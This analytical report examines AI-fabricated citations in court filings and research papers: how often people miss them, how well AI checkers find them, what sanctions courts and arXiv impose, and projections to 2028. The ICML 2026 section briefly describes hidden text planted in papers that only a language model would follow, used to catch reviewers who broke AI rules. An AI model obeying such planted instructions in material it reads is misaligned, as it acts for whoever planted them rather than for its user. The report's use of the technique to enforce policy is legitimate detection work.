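Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on people who work with automated systems. These people often monitor the system too little, which is called automation complacency. It occurs when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Busy lawyers are in much the same position. Liu and colleagues cite three American cases in which lawyers said they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations carefully.

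People also tend to miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a target on a screen. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one.

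*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work, where about 1% of images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity was not the only difference, since the second session was plainly an experiment, but one would expect radiologists to try harder with patients who seem real, and so to miss fewer cancers in their ordinary work.

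Checking citations differs somewhat from searching an image, because a lawyer who looks up every case will discover which ones don't exist, however rare they are. The danger is that the lawyer stops looking them up after hundreds of good citations. Checking whether a source is misrepresented is more like searching an image, because the reader has to judge whether a passage supports a claim.

### Can weaker checking cancel the gain from better models?

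If a model fabricates half as often but people miss 20% of its fabrications instead of 10%, just as many go uncaught. In experiments, the share of targets that people miss has more than doubled, but only after the targets became about 50 times rarer.

| Experiment | Images with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 350 |
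| Wolfe and colleagues | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | 12% | 600 |
| Evans and colleagues | About 1% | 30% | 30 |

The number of missed targets still fell by more than 90%. If the miss rate rose by the same proportion each time targets became half as common, one halving would raise it by 18% to 29%. Halving a model's error rate would then reduce the number of fabrications that checkers miss by 35% to 41% instead of 50%. This evidence suggests that weaker checking would offset only part of the gain.

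The effect could be stronger when errors are very rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those detection rates, players would miss an item that appears 1% of the time in 8 of every 10,000 searches, and one that appears 0.15% of the time in 11. The comparison is rough because frequencies varied within each group, but it suggests that once errors are rare enough, weaker checking could cancel the whole benefit of making them rarer.

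*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". Kunar and colleagues note that forcing people to slow down did little to reduce it, while having two people search the same image helped. In their own experiments, untrained participants missed fewer cancers after being told, falsely, that they were missing about 40% of them, but they also raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people find letters on a screen but not cancers in mammograms. This is a mild warning for courts that rely on signed promises to check.

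Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases to audit their own work. Law firms could similarly plant false citations in internal drafts, count how many the reviewing lawyer catches, and remove the rest before filing. That would measure the escape rate directly, at least within a firm.

### How much do moderators and peer reviewers stop?

Researchers' accounts of their own checking are somewhat inconsistent. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 87% of those who used AI said they always verified the citations it gave them. Yet 41.5% of respondents copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 30 who answered questions about reviewing papers, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

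arXiv's moderators also let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators, helped by automated screening, had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references passed moderation. The moderators do not audit reference lists, so they probably catch invented references mostly because the manuscripts have other faults.

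Journals removed even fewer invented references from the papers they published. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Rates of invented references were markedly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least influential tenth. Among the other journals, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear link to a journal's influence.

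The 85.3% figure leaves out papers that journals rejected, so it understates what peer review stops. Sakai and colleagues found that suspect references were more common in submissions to language-processing conferences than in accepted papers, which suggests that reviewers reject some of the papers that contain them. Reviewers may reject these papers for reasons other than the references, as arXiv's moderators seem to.

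Extra reviewers help little if none of them looks up the references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented citations in NeurIPS papers, each of which had been reviewed by three to five experts. Two of those citations gave the author as "Firstname Lastname". If 23% of reviewers checked references thoroughly, as Xu's survey implies, about two thirds of papers with four reviewers would have at least one reviewer who checked thoroughly. Either reviewers overstate how much they check, or even a thorough check seldom includes a search for every title.

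Court filings have a more motivated reader, because an opposing lawyer can gain from exposing an invented case. But when filers don't check their citations, opponents, law clerks and judges have to, and Liu and colleagues cite several courts that consider them badly placed to do so.

### How well can AI check legal citations?

The LePhantomCite benchmark tests whether AI could take over some of this work. It contains 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from the old appeal briefs that Liu and colleagues used, and half of these excerpts contain false citations they planted. The other 300 are older models' statements of what a real case decided, and only 42 of these statements are correct. Together the texts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false in one of the five ways Liu and colleagues distinguish.

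Researchers tested AI agents that could search CourtListener and the web. Recall is the share of false items that an agent flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

| | GPT-5 as an agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Recall, all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Recall, nonexistent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Recall, mismatched case name | 100% | 83.8% |
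| Recall, inexact quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Recall, misrepresented case | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Recall, wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |

GPT-5 found more errors, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms. The search tools made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

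Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, partly because many page numbers are available only through Westlaw and Lexis. About a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, and even a better model cannot check a page number without access to it.

The benchmark probably makes nonexistent cases too easy to find, because the researchers ensured that planted citations were false by using series of law reports that do not exist. ChatGPT's inventions can look more convincing, because some carry the reference number of a real case. But GPT-5 also caught every error of that kind, so the method alone does not explain the good results for invented cases.

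### Why most alarms would be false

About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false. In most real documents the share is much lower, so a larger part of a checker's flags will be mistaken. Let b be the share of citations that are false, r the checker's recall and f the share of good citations that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Claude Code's results imply that f is about 6%. If it caught 62.8% of the 1,107 false citations, it made about 695 correct flags. If those were 76.1% of all its flags, it also wrongly flagged about 218 of the 3,392 good citations. These figures are approximate because an agent can flag several parts of one citation.

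If 10 of 1,000 citations were false, the checker would catch about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the 990 good ones. That is about nine false alarms for each false citation it caught. In the same set, GPT-5 would catch 8 of the false citations but wrongly flag almost 400 good ones.

A checker that raises nine false alarms for each real error can still be useful. A person would have about 65 flagged citations to examine instead of 1,000, and about one in ten would be fabricated instead of one in a hundred, which should make the fabrications harder to overlook. The bigger problem is the four fabricated citations that the checker doesn't flag. If a lawyer who used to miss 10% of errors adds a checker that misses 37%, only 3.7% of errors will get past both, assuming that their mistakes are independent. But if the lawyer relaxes and starts to miss 30%, about 11% will get past both, slightly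 more than the lawyer used to miss alone.

False alarms can also ruin an audit. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), İlter corrects an earlier version of the study, which had reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces turned valid identifiers into broken ones. İlter reread the papers' source files and found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated. İlter matched 731 of the 939 citations flagged in the first version to references in the source files, and none of the 731 was fabricated.

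### Why a plain lookup does better

A lookup checks only whether a case with a given name and number exists. With a complete database, it flags every invented case and no real ones. If the database lacks one real case in 1,000 and all ten false citations in the example are inventions, the lookup flags all ten, along with about one real case.

Free American databases are not that complete. With CourtListener's gap of about a tenth, a lookup would raise 99 false alarms in the example, more than Claude Code's 59. Most of that gap comes from citations with private Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which software can recognise and report as "could not check" instead of "false". This removes most of the false alarms, but an invented citation with a made-up Westlaw number would also go unchecked. Canada has less of a problem because CanLII, a free database, covers all Canadian courts. One Canadian tribunal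 wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

Lookups cannot detect misrepresented sources, and they can miss fabrications built from parts of real references. Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter found were of this kind. Two of them gave a real paper's arXiv number but changed its title and listed false authors, so looking up the number alone would have confirmed them. An automatic comparison of author names exposed only two of the nine, and İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

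Software can check scientific references cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers with RefChecker, which combines database lookups with a web search for doubtful cases, at about $0.04 per paper. At that price, scanning 2.5 million papers, as many as Zhao's team did, would cost about $100,000. The larger expense is people's time to check what the software flags. Xu's team of 16 needed about a month to check 2,530 references that their software had flagged, and confirmed 739 as invalid.

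*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* compares five such tools on 104 references from three documents.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Good references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. It must flag a smaller share in some settings, because very few references failed in Russinovich's own scans. The testers probably counted milder warnings that Russinovich's team ignored, and some tools had trouble reading references from PDFs. Still, an editor who ran RefChecker as the testers did would have to check many good references by hand.

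### Requiring two models to agree

False alarms are less burdensome if a second model filters the first one's answers. Demir tried this on the test in which models must pick the holding of a cited case or answer "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash alone picked a wrong holding on 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its answer only if pplx-decider, one of the decision models, gave the same answer.

| | Gemini alone | Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees |
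|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4% | 9.4% |
| Unnecessary reviews by a person | 3.0% | 12.7% |
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 78.0% |

The second model halved the wrong citations and added only about 1% to the cost of running the test, but a person had to review many more items that did contain the right holding. Wrong citations fell by 9.0 percentage points and these unnecessary reviews rose by 9.7. Using the second model is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 8% worse than an unnecessary review, and in legal work it is almost certainly much worse.

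The gain would have been larger if the two models made unrelated mistakes. When Gemini was wrong, pplx-decider chose the same wrong answer about half the time, although it was wrong on only 27% of items overall. Some items are evidently hard for both models, so adding a third or fourth model would probably bring smaller gains.

### Who runs these checks now?

Scientific conferences have begun to check citations systematically. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports that ACL, a leading language-processing conference, checked the final versions of its accepted papers in 2026 and found references to nonexistent work in more than 100 of them, all of which had already passed peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* notes that peer review still does not include systematic citation checks, though 70% of the researchers in Xu's survey strongly support automated ones.

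Lawyers, clerks and judges in American courts still do most of the checking by hand, according to Liu and colleagues, who suggest that AI agents could screen filings for clerks. But GPT-5 often ran out of steps on short excerpts, and an agent with that problem would struggle with whole briefs.

Law firms can afford the commercial databases that make lookups reliable, but many cannot send client documents to an outside AI service. Demir proposes a small model that runs on a firm's own computer. It was trained only on the output of the decision model Jev and matched Jev's accuracy almost exactly, at 64%. Because the model is wrong on more than a third of items, it can help a lawyer decide what to read first, but the lawyer still has to do the reading.

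Self-represented litigants are probably the least likely to run a separate checker, but a check built into the chatbot would still reach them. Before showing an answer, the chatbot could look up each case it cites and remove or mark any it cannot find. This would lower the error rate per use rather than the escape rate, so it would work even for people who never check anything. It would also cost much less than a full check by an agent, since most cases need only one lookup.

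## Do sanctions, bans and disclosure rules reduce fabrications?

Checking takes time, and people may skip it if they expect to get away with it. Courts and publishers can make that riskier by punishing people who submit fabrications. For someone who weighs only time and money, checking is worthwhile when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > cost of checking

A person gets caught only if the draft contains a fabrication and someone notices it. Suppose a lawyer needs two hours, worth $600, to look up 30 citations. Suppose also that opponents and judges notice the fabrication in one in ten briefs that contain one. The table shows the effect of a $3,000 fine under these assumptions.

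| Error rate per citation | Drafts with a fabrication | Average fine risked by not checking | Fine needed to justify a $600 check | Fine needed to justify a $50 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | $78 | $23,000 | $1,900 |
| 0.1% | 3% | $9 | $203,000 | $17,000 |

At the 1% error rate, a lawyer who doesn't check saves $600 and risks losing $78 on average. The deterrent weakens as models improve, because careless lawyers get caught less often, but it strengthens as checking gets cheaper. If software cut the cost of a check to $50, a $3,000 fine would be enough to deter lawyers from skipping it at the 1% error rate, but not at the lower rate.

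Lawyers risk their reputation, their clients and sometimes their licence as well as a fine. But a lawyer who has never heard that chatbots invent cases does not see the risk, so a larger fine will not deter them.

### What American courts impose

Charlotin's database records no payment by most of the lawyers in it. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, or 27%. The median of those figures, which include awards of the other side's legal fees as well as fines, was $3,000, and 69 were $5,000 or more. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a recent Delaware case close to the median, in which a federal magistrate judge issued $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers over a brief from the year before.

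The largest figure is $110,204.38, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* breaks it down into a $15,500 penalty and the other side's fees, divided between two lawyers. The court also dismissed the claims. Someone had deleted the fake cases from the filing but left in the statements of law they supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup.

Suspensions are rarer than fines but much harsher than a typical one. In 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer, Crabill, for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had discovered his false citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The law firm Steptoe quotes the court as saying that a competent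 lawyer "must also read and reason", not just confirm that the cited cases exist. European courts have started to impose similar penalties. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports a ban over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

How lawyers respond to being caught affects the penalty. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent American cases involving lawyers. Nearly every serious error brought a serious consequence, but such consequences were much less common when the lawyer promptly admitted the problem. Lawyers with smaller errors may find it easier to confess, which would explain part of the difference. But judges have also said that candor affects the penalty. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had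 been more forthcoming. This leniency gives lawyers a good reason to correct the record quickly, which limits the damage, but it also weakens the incentive to check for those prepared to admit their errors.

The typical case has not become more costly, although record fines make the news. Langham counted the penalties in the American entries, including those for self-represented litigants.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
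|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| Referrals to disciplinary authorities | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |
| Monetary sanctions above $50,000 | 4 | 2 |

The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by half and the share with a referral fell by almost three quarters, though Langham reads these numbers as a crackdown. Some 2026 cases were probably still waiting for a decision on sanctions, since the second order in *Couvrette* came more than three months after the first. But to match the 2025 rate, courts would have had to impose 66 more monetary sanctions, more than doubling the total. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* puts penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000, which is about $310 for each of the 462 decisions that Robert gives for that quarter worldwide.

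Courts can also raise the chance of detection, which has the same effect in the formula as raising the fine. Currier, who writes an ethics blog, quotes an ABA Journal report that judges have begun to admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in their opponents' filings.

Low detection also explains why deterrent penalties can seem unfair. If courts catch one offender in ten, a penalty has to be ten times the harm to make lawyers take the full harm into account. *Reasonable or Overreach?*, an article from EDRM, a group for lawyers who work with electronic evidence, criticises the sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn* on these grounds. The motions had described the law correctly and the false citations did not substantively prejudice the other side, so the main justifications for sweeping sanctions were deterrence and the court's authority.

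### Rules about checking and disclosure

Under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, anyone who signs a filing already vouches for having made a reasonable inquiry into it. New rules mostly spell out what this means for AI. Demir describes two proposals:

- The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate.
- Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

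California also requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. The rule applies to the courts' own use of AI, not to lawyers' filings.

EDRM's *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context* (2026) reports that the referee in a Florida disciplinary case found a fundamental breakdown in a lawyer's candour and diligence. The invented citations supported that finding but did not trigger the discipline, so the case does not show that Florida punishes isolated errors severely. California Courts Newsroom's *'Figuring Out How to Deal With This'* (2026) notes that courts elsewhere were still unsure in April 2026 how hard to pursue formal discipline.

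The Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certification with every filing and decided against it. Such a rule could remind lawyers of a duty they already have just before they file, but it would also add paperwork. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement only on the firm it sanctioned.

A requirement to verify citations should work better than a requirement to disclose AI use, because a lawyer's compliance with a disclosure rule does not depend on whether the citations are real. In one American case, a lawyer said he had truthfully certified that he did not write a brief with AI, but he had not checked sources that other lawyers gave him. The judge replied that the certification had covered every citation, whoever supplied it.

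### Why self-represented litigants are hard to reach

About 60% of recorded American cases involve self-represented litigants, and the strongest penalties do not apply to them. They have no law licence to suspend, courts cannot refer them to a bar for discipline, and California's proposed rule would not bind them.

Judges can fine self-represented litigants for fabricated citations. Rule 11 even allows a fine against them for a baseless legal argument, though not against a client whose lawyer made the argument (Alexander, 2026). But more than a third of the self-represented plaintiffs in Cohen-Sasson's data had their court fees waived, and many of them could not pay a fine. Judges are also sometimes lenient. According to Charlotin, a man who cited fictitious authorities in Western Australia in 2023 lost his appeal but received no further penalty because he had no lawyer. A Maine court was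 harsher that year, dismissing a complaint and ordering the plaintiff to pay the other side's fees and costs.

Losing a case can be a harsher penalty than any fine, but it deters only people who know it could happen. Most self-represented plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written were appearing for the first time in Cohen-Sasson's data, and they have little reason to follow news about sanctions against lawyers. A statement like the one Texas proposes could help mainly by warning them before they file that AI invents cases. Courts could test this by adding a warning to the filing forms in some districts and comparing the rates of false citations there with the rates in other districts.

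### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. Examples are invented references, a leftover comment from the chatbot, and a table with instructions to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich reasoned that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (FlowingData, 2026).

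A banned author may not submit to arXiv for a year. After that, new papers must first pass peer review elsewhere. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the peer-review requirement applies in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically ends after three papers. The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm each ban and that authors can appeal.

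arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, which gives each of them a reason to look through the reference list. The ban also protects arXiv even if it deters nobody, because a banned author cannot submit again.

Critics disagree about whether the ban is too harsh or too lenient, and whether arXiv can enforce it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality papers. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University points out that Zhao's estimates imply thousands of offending manuscripts a year. Judging each one and hearing appeals would be a lot of work, and punishing only a few would leave authors little reason to check. If 5,000 manuscripts a year contained invented references and arXiv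 punished 100 of them, an offending author would have a 2% chance of being punished. Two critics in Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* want journals to retract papers with hallucinated references, and one calls a one-year ban lenient.

arXiv does not seem to have published the number of bans. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), known in English as The Paper, summarises a Nature report that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over hallucinated references, but gives no figure. It adds that nearly 300 volunteers moderate about 1,000 papers a day, which leaves little time for reading reference lists. arXiv uses software to identify suspect papers and is testing language models for moderation, but Dietterich says that those are still far from ready. Scanning a month's submissions with RefChecker would cost less than $2,000 at Russinovich's price,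 so the main constraint is the time people need to confirm what the software flags.

Nobody has published a before-and-after measurement of invented references either. Monthly submissions to arXiv rose from about 30,000 in the spring and early summer to 40,363 in September. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this limit a stopgap. Submissions still reached about 42,000 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The ban did not reduce the number of papers, but the remaining authors may have checked their references more carefully.

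Repeating Zhao's audit would help settle this. Better models should reduce invented references on all preprint servers, so if the rate fell faster on arXiv than on bioRxiv and SSRN after May 2026, the ban would be a likely reason. This assumes those other servers did not introduce similar penalties at the same time. Researchers would also need to check whether papers rejected by arXiv appeared elsewhere with the same false references.

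### An experiment with peer reviewers

Conferences can punish authors quickly by desk-rejecting their papers (turning them down without review). There seem to be no published figures on how often ACL or other conferences do this because of invented references. The closest thing to a test of such policies concerns a different offence, reviewers' misuse of AI.

At ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, some reviewers were banned from using language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned the policy for some papers and reviewers and later ran an anonymous survey. The conference also put hidden text in papers with instructions that only a language model would follow, which exposed several hundred reviews that broke the rules. Many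 reviewers had submitted papers of their own, and ICML desk-rejected the papers of those it caught.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who reported using AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviewers who reported breaking their policy | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that a detector classed as human-written | 52.2% | 37.0% |

The ban clearly changed behaviour, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Reported AI use differed by 69 percentage points between policies, while the detector found a gap of only 15. Reviewers who broke the ban may have been reluctant to admit it or to answer the survey. The detector may also have mistaken some polished human writing for AI text. Reviewers could state which policy they preferred, so part of the survey gap may reflect differences between the reviewers under each policy.

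These results apply only partly to fabrications. The experiment did not measure invented references, and because both groups faced penalties, it compared a strict rule with a looser one, not punishment with no punishment. It does show that many experts will break a rule they know about, even when their own paper is at stake. Reviewers often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the rule allowed. A duty to check citations is clearer, and a reference to a nonexistent paper is much better evidence of a violation than a detector's score. But some lawyers also blame workload for unchecked citations.

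Kim and colleagues also cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees reported using AI against their organisation's policy, and more than half reported concealing their use. Rules that depend on people disclosing AI use are therefore likely to miss much of it.

### Has deterrence failed?

Rodriguez (2026), in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, concludes that courts apply Rule 11 inconsistently to AI errors and that their sanctions have failed to deter lawyers. The growth in cases up to early 2026 is consistent with this conclusion, but cases could also have grown if sanctions deterred the lawyers who knew about them while new users kept arriving. Without sanctions, the number of cases might have grown even faster.

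The recent fall in cases seems to owe more to something that affected both lawyers and self-represented litigants, such as the better models that Charlotin credits, than to penalties. Lawyers face heavier penalties and hear more about them, so if penalties had a large effect, lawyers should have improved faster. But their share of recorded American cases has stayed at about 40%. Lawyers may also have increased their use of AI faster, which would hide some deterrence.

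Repeat offenders show that some people do not respond even to an obvious risk. Once a court or an opponent has challenged a lawyer's citations, someone will almost certainly check the next filing, so on the simple economic view the lawyer should check it first. Yet in the New York case *LeTennier*, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the court that 90% were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports a $5,000 sanction for this. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, who replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more. *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* mentions another lawyer sanctioned for continuing after a warning.

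These cases do not show how often sanctioned lawyers offend again. A low number of known repeat offenders could mean that a first sanction usually works or that courts miss most later offences.

Sanctions may do more good when they change how a firm works. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in Philadelphia punished two lawyers over at least eight false citations. He ordered one to pay $4,000 to a legal aid provider and the other to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson". The American Bar Association already tells managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. But the firm in *Johnson v. Dunn* had written policies and an AI committee before its lawyers filed invented citations. A firm could guard against this by having someone other than the author look up every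 citation before filing.

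## What do past predictions and simple projections suggest?

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison guessed that news of *Mata v. Avianca* would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in a post about Charlotin's database, he called that guess naive. The database then held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. Willison's guess was about how lawyers would behave, and so about the number of cases. Many other predictions are about how often models make things up, and either kind can come true without the other.

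### Predictions about error rates

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Nieman Lab. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a similar prediction from a former Google researcher. Both were too optimistic. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 still invented or misnamed 6.57% of the cases it cited in the Princeton test. For invented references in literature reviews, Suleyman's prediction now seems to have come true about a year late, and only for the best models.

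Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, made the safer prediction that hallucinations would keep falling as models grew. This prediction has been right over the longer run, although the default ChatGPT models got worse at legal citations between mid-2024 and late 2025.

Manifold users also bet play money on whether LLM hallucinations will be fixed. In November 2025, the chance of a yes on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* was 8%. In a second market, on whether they will be fixed by the end of 2028, the chance fell from 49% in April 2025 to 40% in February 2026.

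The 2028 price is hard to interpret because the rules are loose. In the comments on Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, the market's creator says that products with web search count, and suggests that a reputable report of a 95% reduction would be enough for a yes. He also says he would resolve it as no if he could copy a prompt that still caused a hallucination, which could easily be possible even after a 95% reduction. There seems to be no market on the number of fabricated citations in courts or journals, which would be easier to settle.

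### Predictions about totals

Gartner (2025), a business research company, predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026. That forecast concerns wrongful deaths, so the 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database are not evidence for or against it. Gartner also expects AI regulatory violations to cause a 30% increase in legal disputes for technology companies by 2028, which is also a different kind of harm from fabrication.

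The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026), published in January, includes more relevant predictions from lawyers. Ken Withers of the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, wrote that he would be most surprised if lawyers stopped citing fictitious law. Shaun Jamison of Purdue Global Law School also expected them to continue. Both were right, and there have been hundreds of American cases involving lawyers in 2026. Remco Visser, co-founder of the software company Saga, expected that automatic checks and reasoning models would stop hallucinations from being a top problem during the year. His prediction was premature for 2026 as a whole, but the number of decisions has been falling since the first quarter.

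Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), published the same month, described an "explosion" of cases and suggested that education might at least flatten the curve. The curve did flatten within months, though Charlotin attributes this mostly to better models.

Extending the trend would have given a much worse forecast. Recorded decisions rose from 1.6 a day in May 2025 to 3.6 a day in November, and the same growth rate would have brought them to about 18 a day by November 2026. The count so far for October and November 2026 is 2.2 a day.

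### Will the problem correct itself?

Liu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that "the problem is not yet self-correcting". They gave three reasons: error rates were no longer falling consistently, newer models cite more cases per document, and cheaper drafting will probably bring more filings. They also doubt that sanctions can correct the problem, because courts impose them unevenly and only after the damage is done.

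Charlotin is more hopeful. He told Robert that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue". If he is right, a chatbot that looks up every case before showing an answer could remove most invented citations, even if lawyers behaved as they do now.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues also want automatic checking, along with free access to court records and guidance for people without lawyers, but they reject the idea that better models will be enough. Their third reason still holds, though the first depends on models that are now at least a year old.

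That delay is normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compare language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old. Projections based on published error rates will therefore tend to be too pessimistic about the newest tools, though they may be about right for people who still use old ones.

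Scott Milner, a partner at the law firm Morgan Lewis, raised a different objection in The National Law Review. He expects the remaining hallucinations to become harder to detect as models improve, because they will look more plausible. In the harm formula, that would raise the escape rate as the error rate falls.

### A projection to the end of 2028

The projection uses three inputs from the harm formula. "Use" means the number of documents multiplied by the number of claims that AI supplies in each. Each input is a multiple of its level in the filings that led to the court decisions of the third quarter of 2026, when there were about 125 decisions a month. The projection assumes that average harm and the share of cases that someone notices and logs stay fixed.

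The ranges are judgments based on the evidence so far:

- **Use: 1.5 to 4.5 times today's level.** At the low end, the share of federal complaints with AI text rises from 18% to 24% and the number of documents grows by 10%. At the high end, the share reaches 54%, there are 25% more documents and each contains 20% more claims. Gartner (2026) expects legal technology budgets to double by 2028, which would fit the middle of the range, though spending is only a rough guide to use.
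- **Error rate: 0.04 to 1 times today's level.** The upper end means no improvement at all in the tools that most people use. The lower end assumes that most tools look up their own citations.
- **Escape rate: 0.5 to 2 times today's level.** The experiments on rare targets suggest that people miss 18% to 29% more each time errors become half as common. Automatic checks by courts and publishers would push the other way.

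For invented sources, these inputs give three quite different results.

| | Use outruns accuracy | The two roughly cancel | Automatic checking becomes standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Error rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| Escape rate | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Invented sources in finished work | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Court decisions a month | 340 | 120 | 14 |

In the first case, AI text spreads to most filings while the tools become only twice as reliable. Recorded decisions nearly triple.

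In the second scenario, use grows two and a half times and people check a little less carefully, so the error rate has to fall by about 70% to keep the total from rising. If GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% is a fair starting point, the free chatbots of 2028 would need a rate below about 2%.

The third case assumes the same improvement in the models themselves. In addition, 90% of AI drafting goes through tools that look up each citation and remove 95% of the invented ones. The error rate then falls to

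0.3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.04

With so few errors left, people would probably check much less, and the share they miss might rise to 2.2 times its present level. The case assumes that courts and publishers also run lookups and catch half of the errors people miss, which brings the share that escapes down to 1.1 times its present level. One way to catch that many is the "Hyperlink Rule" that Oliver Roberts, editor-in-chief of The National Law Review, expected courts to adopt. Lawyers would have to link every authority they cite to a reputable database, which they couldn't do for an invented case.

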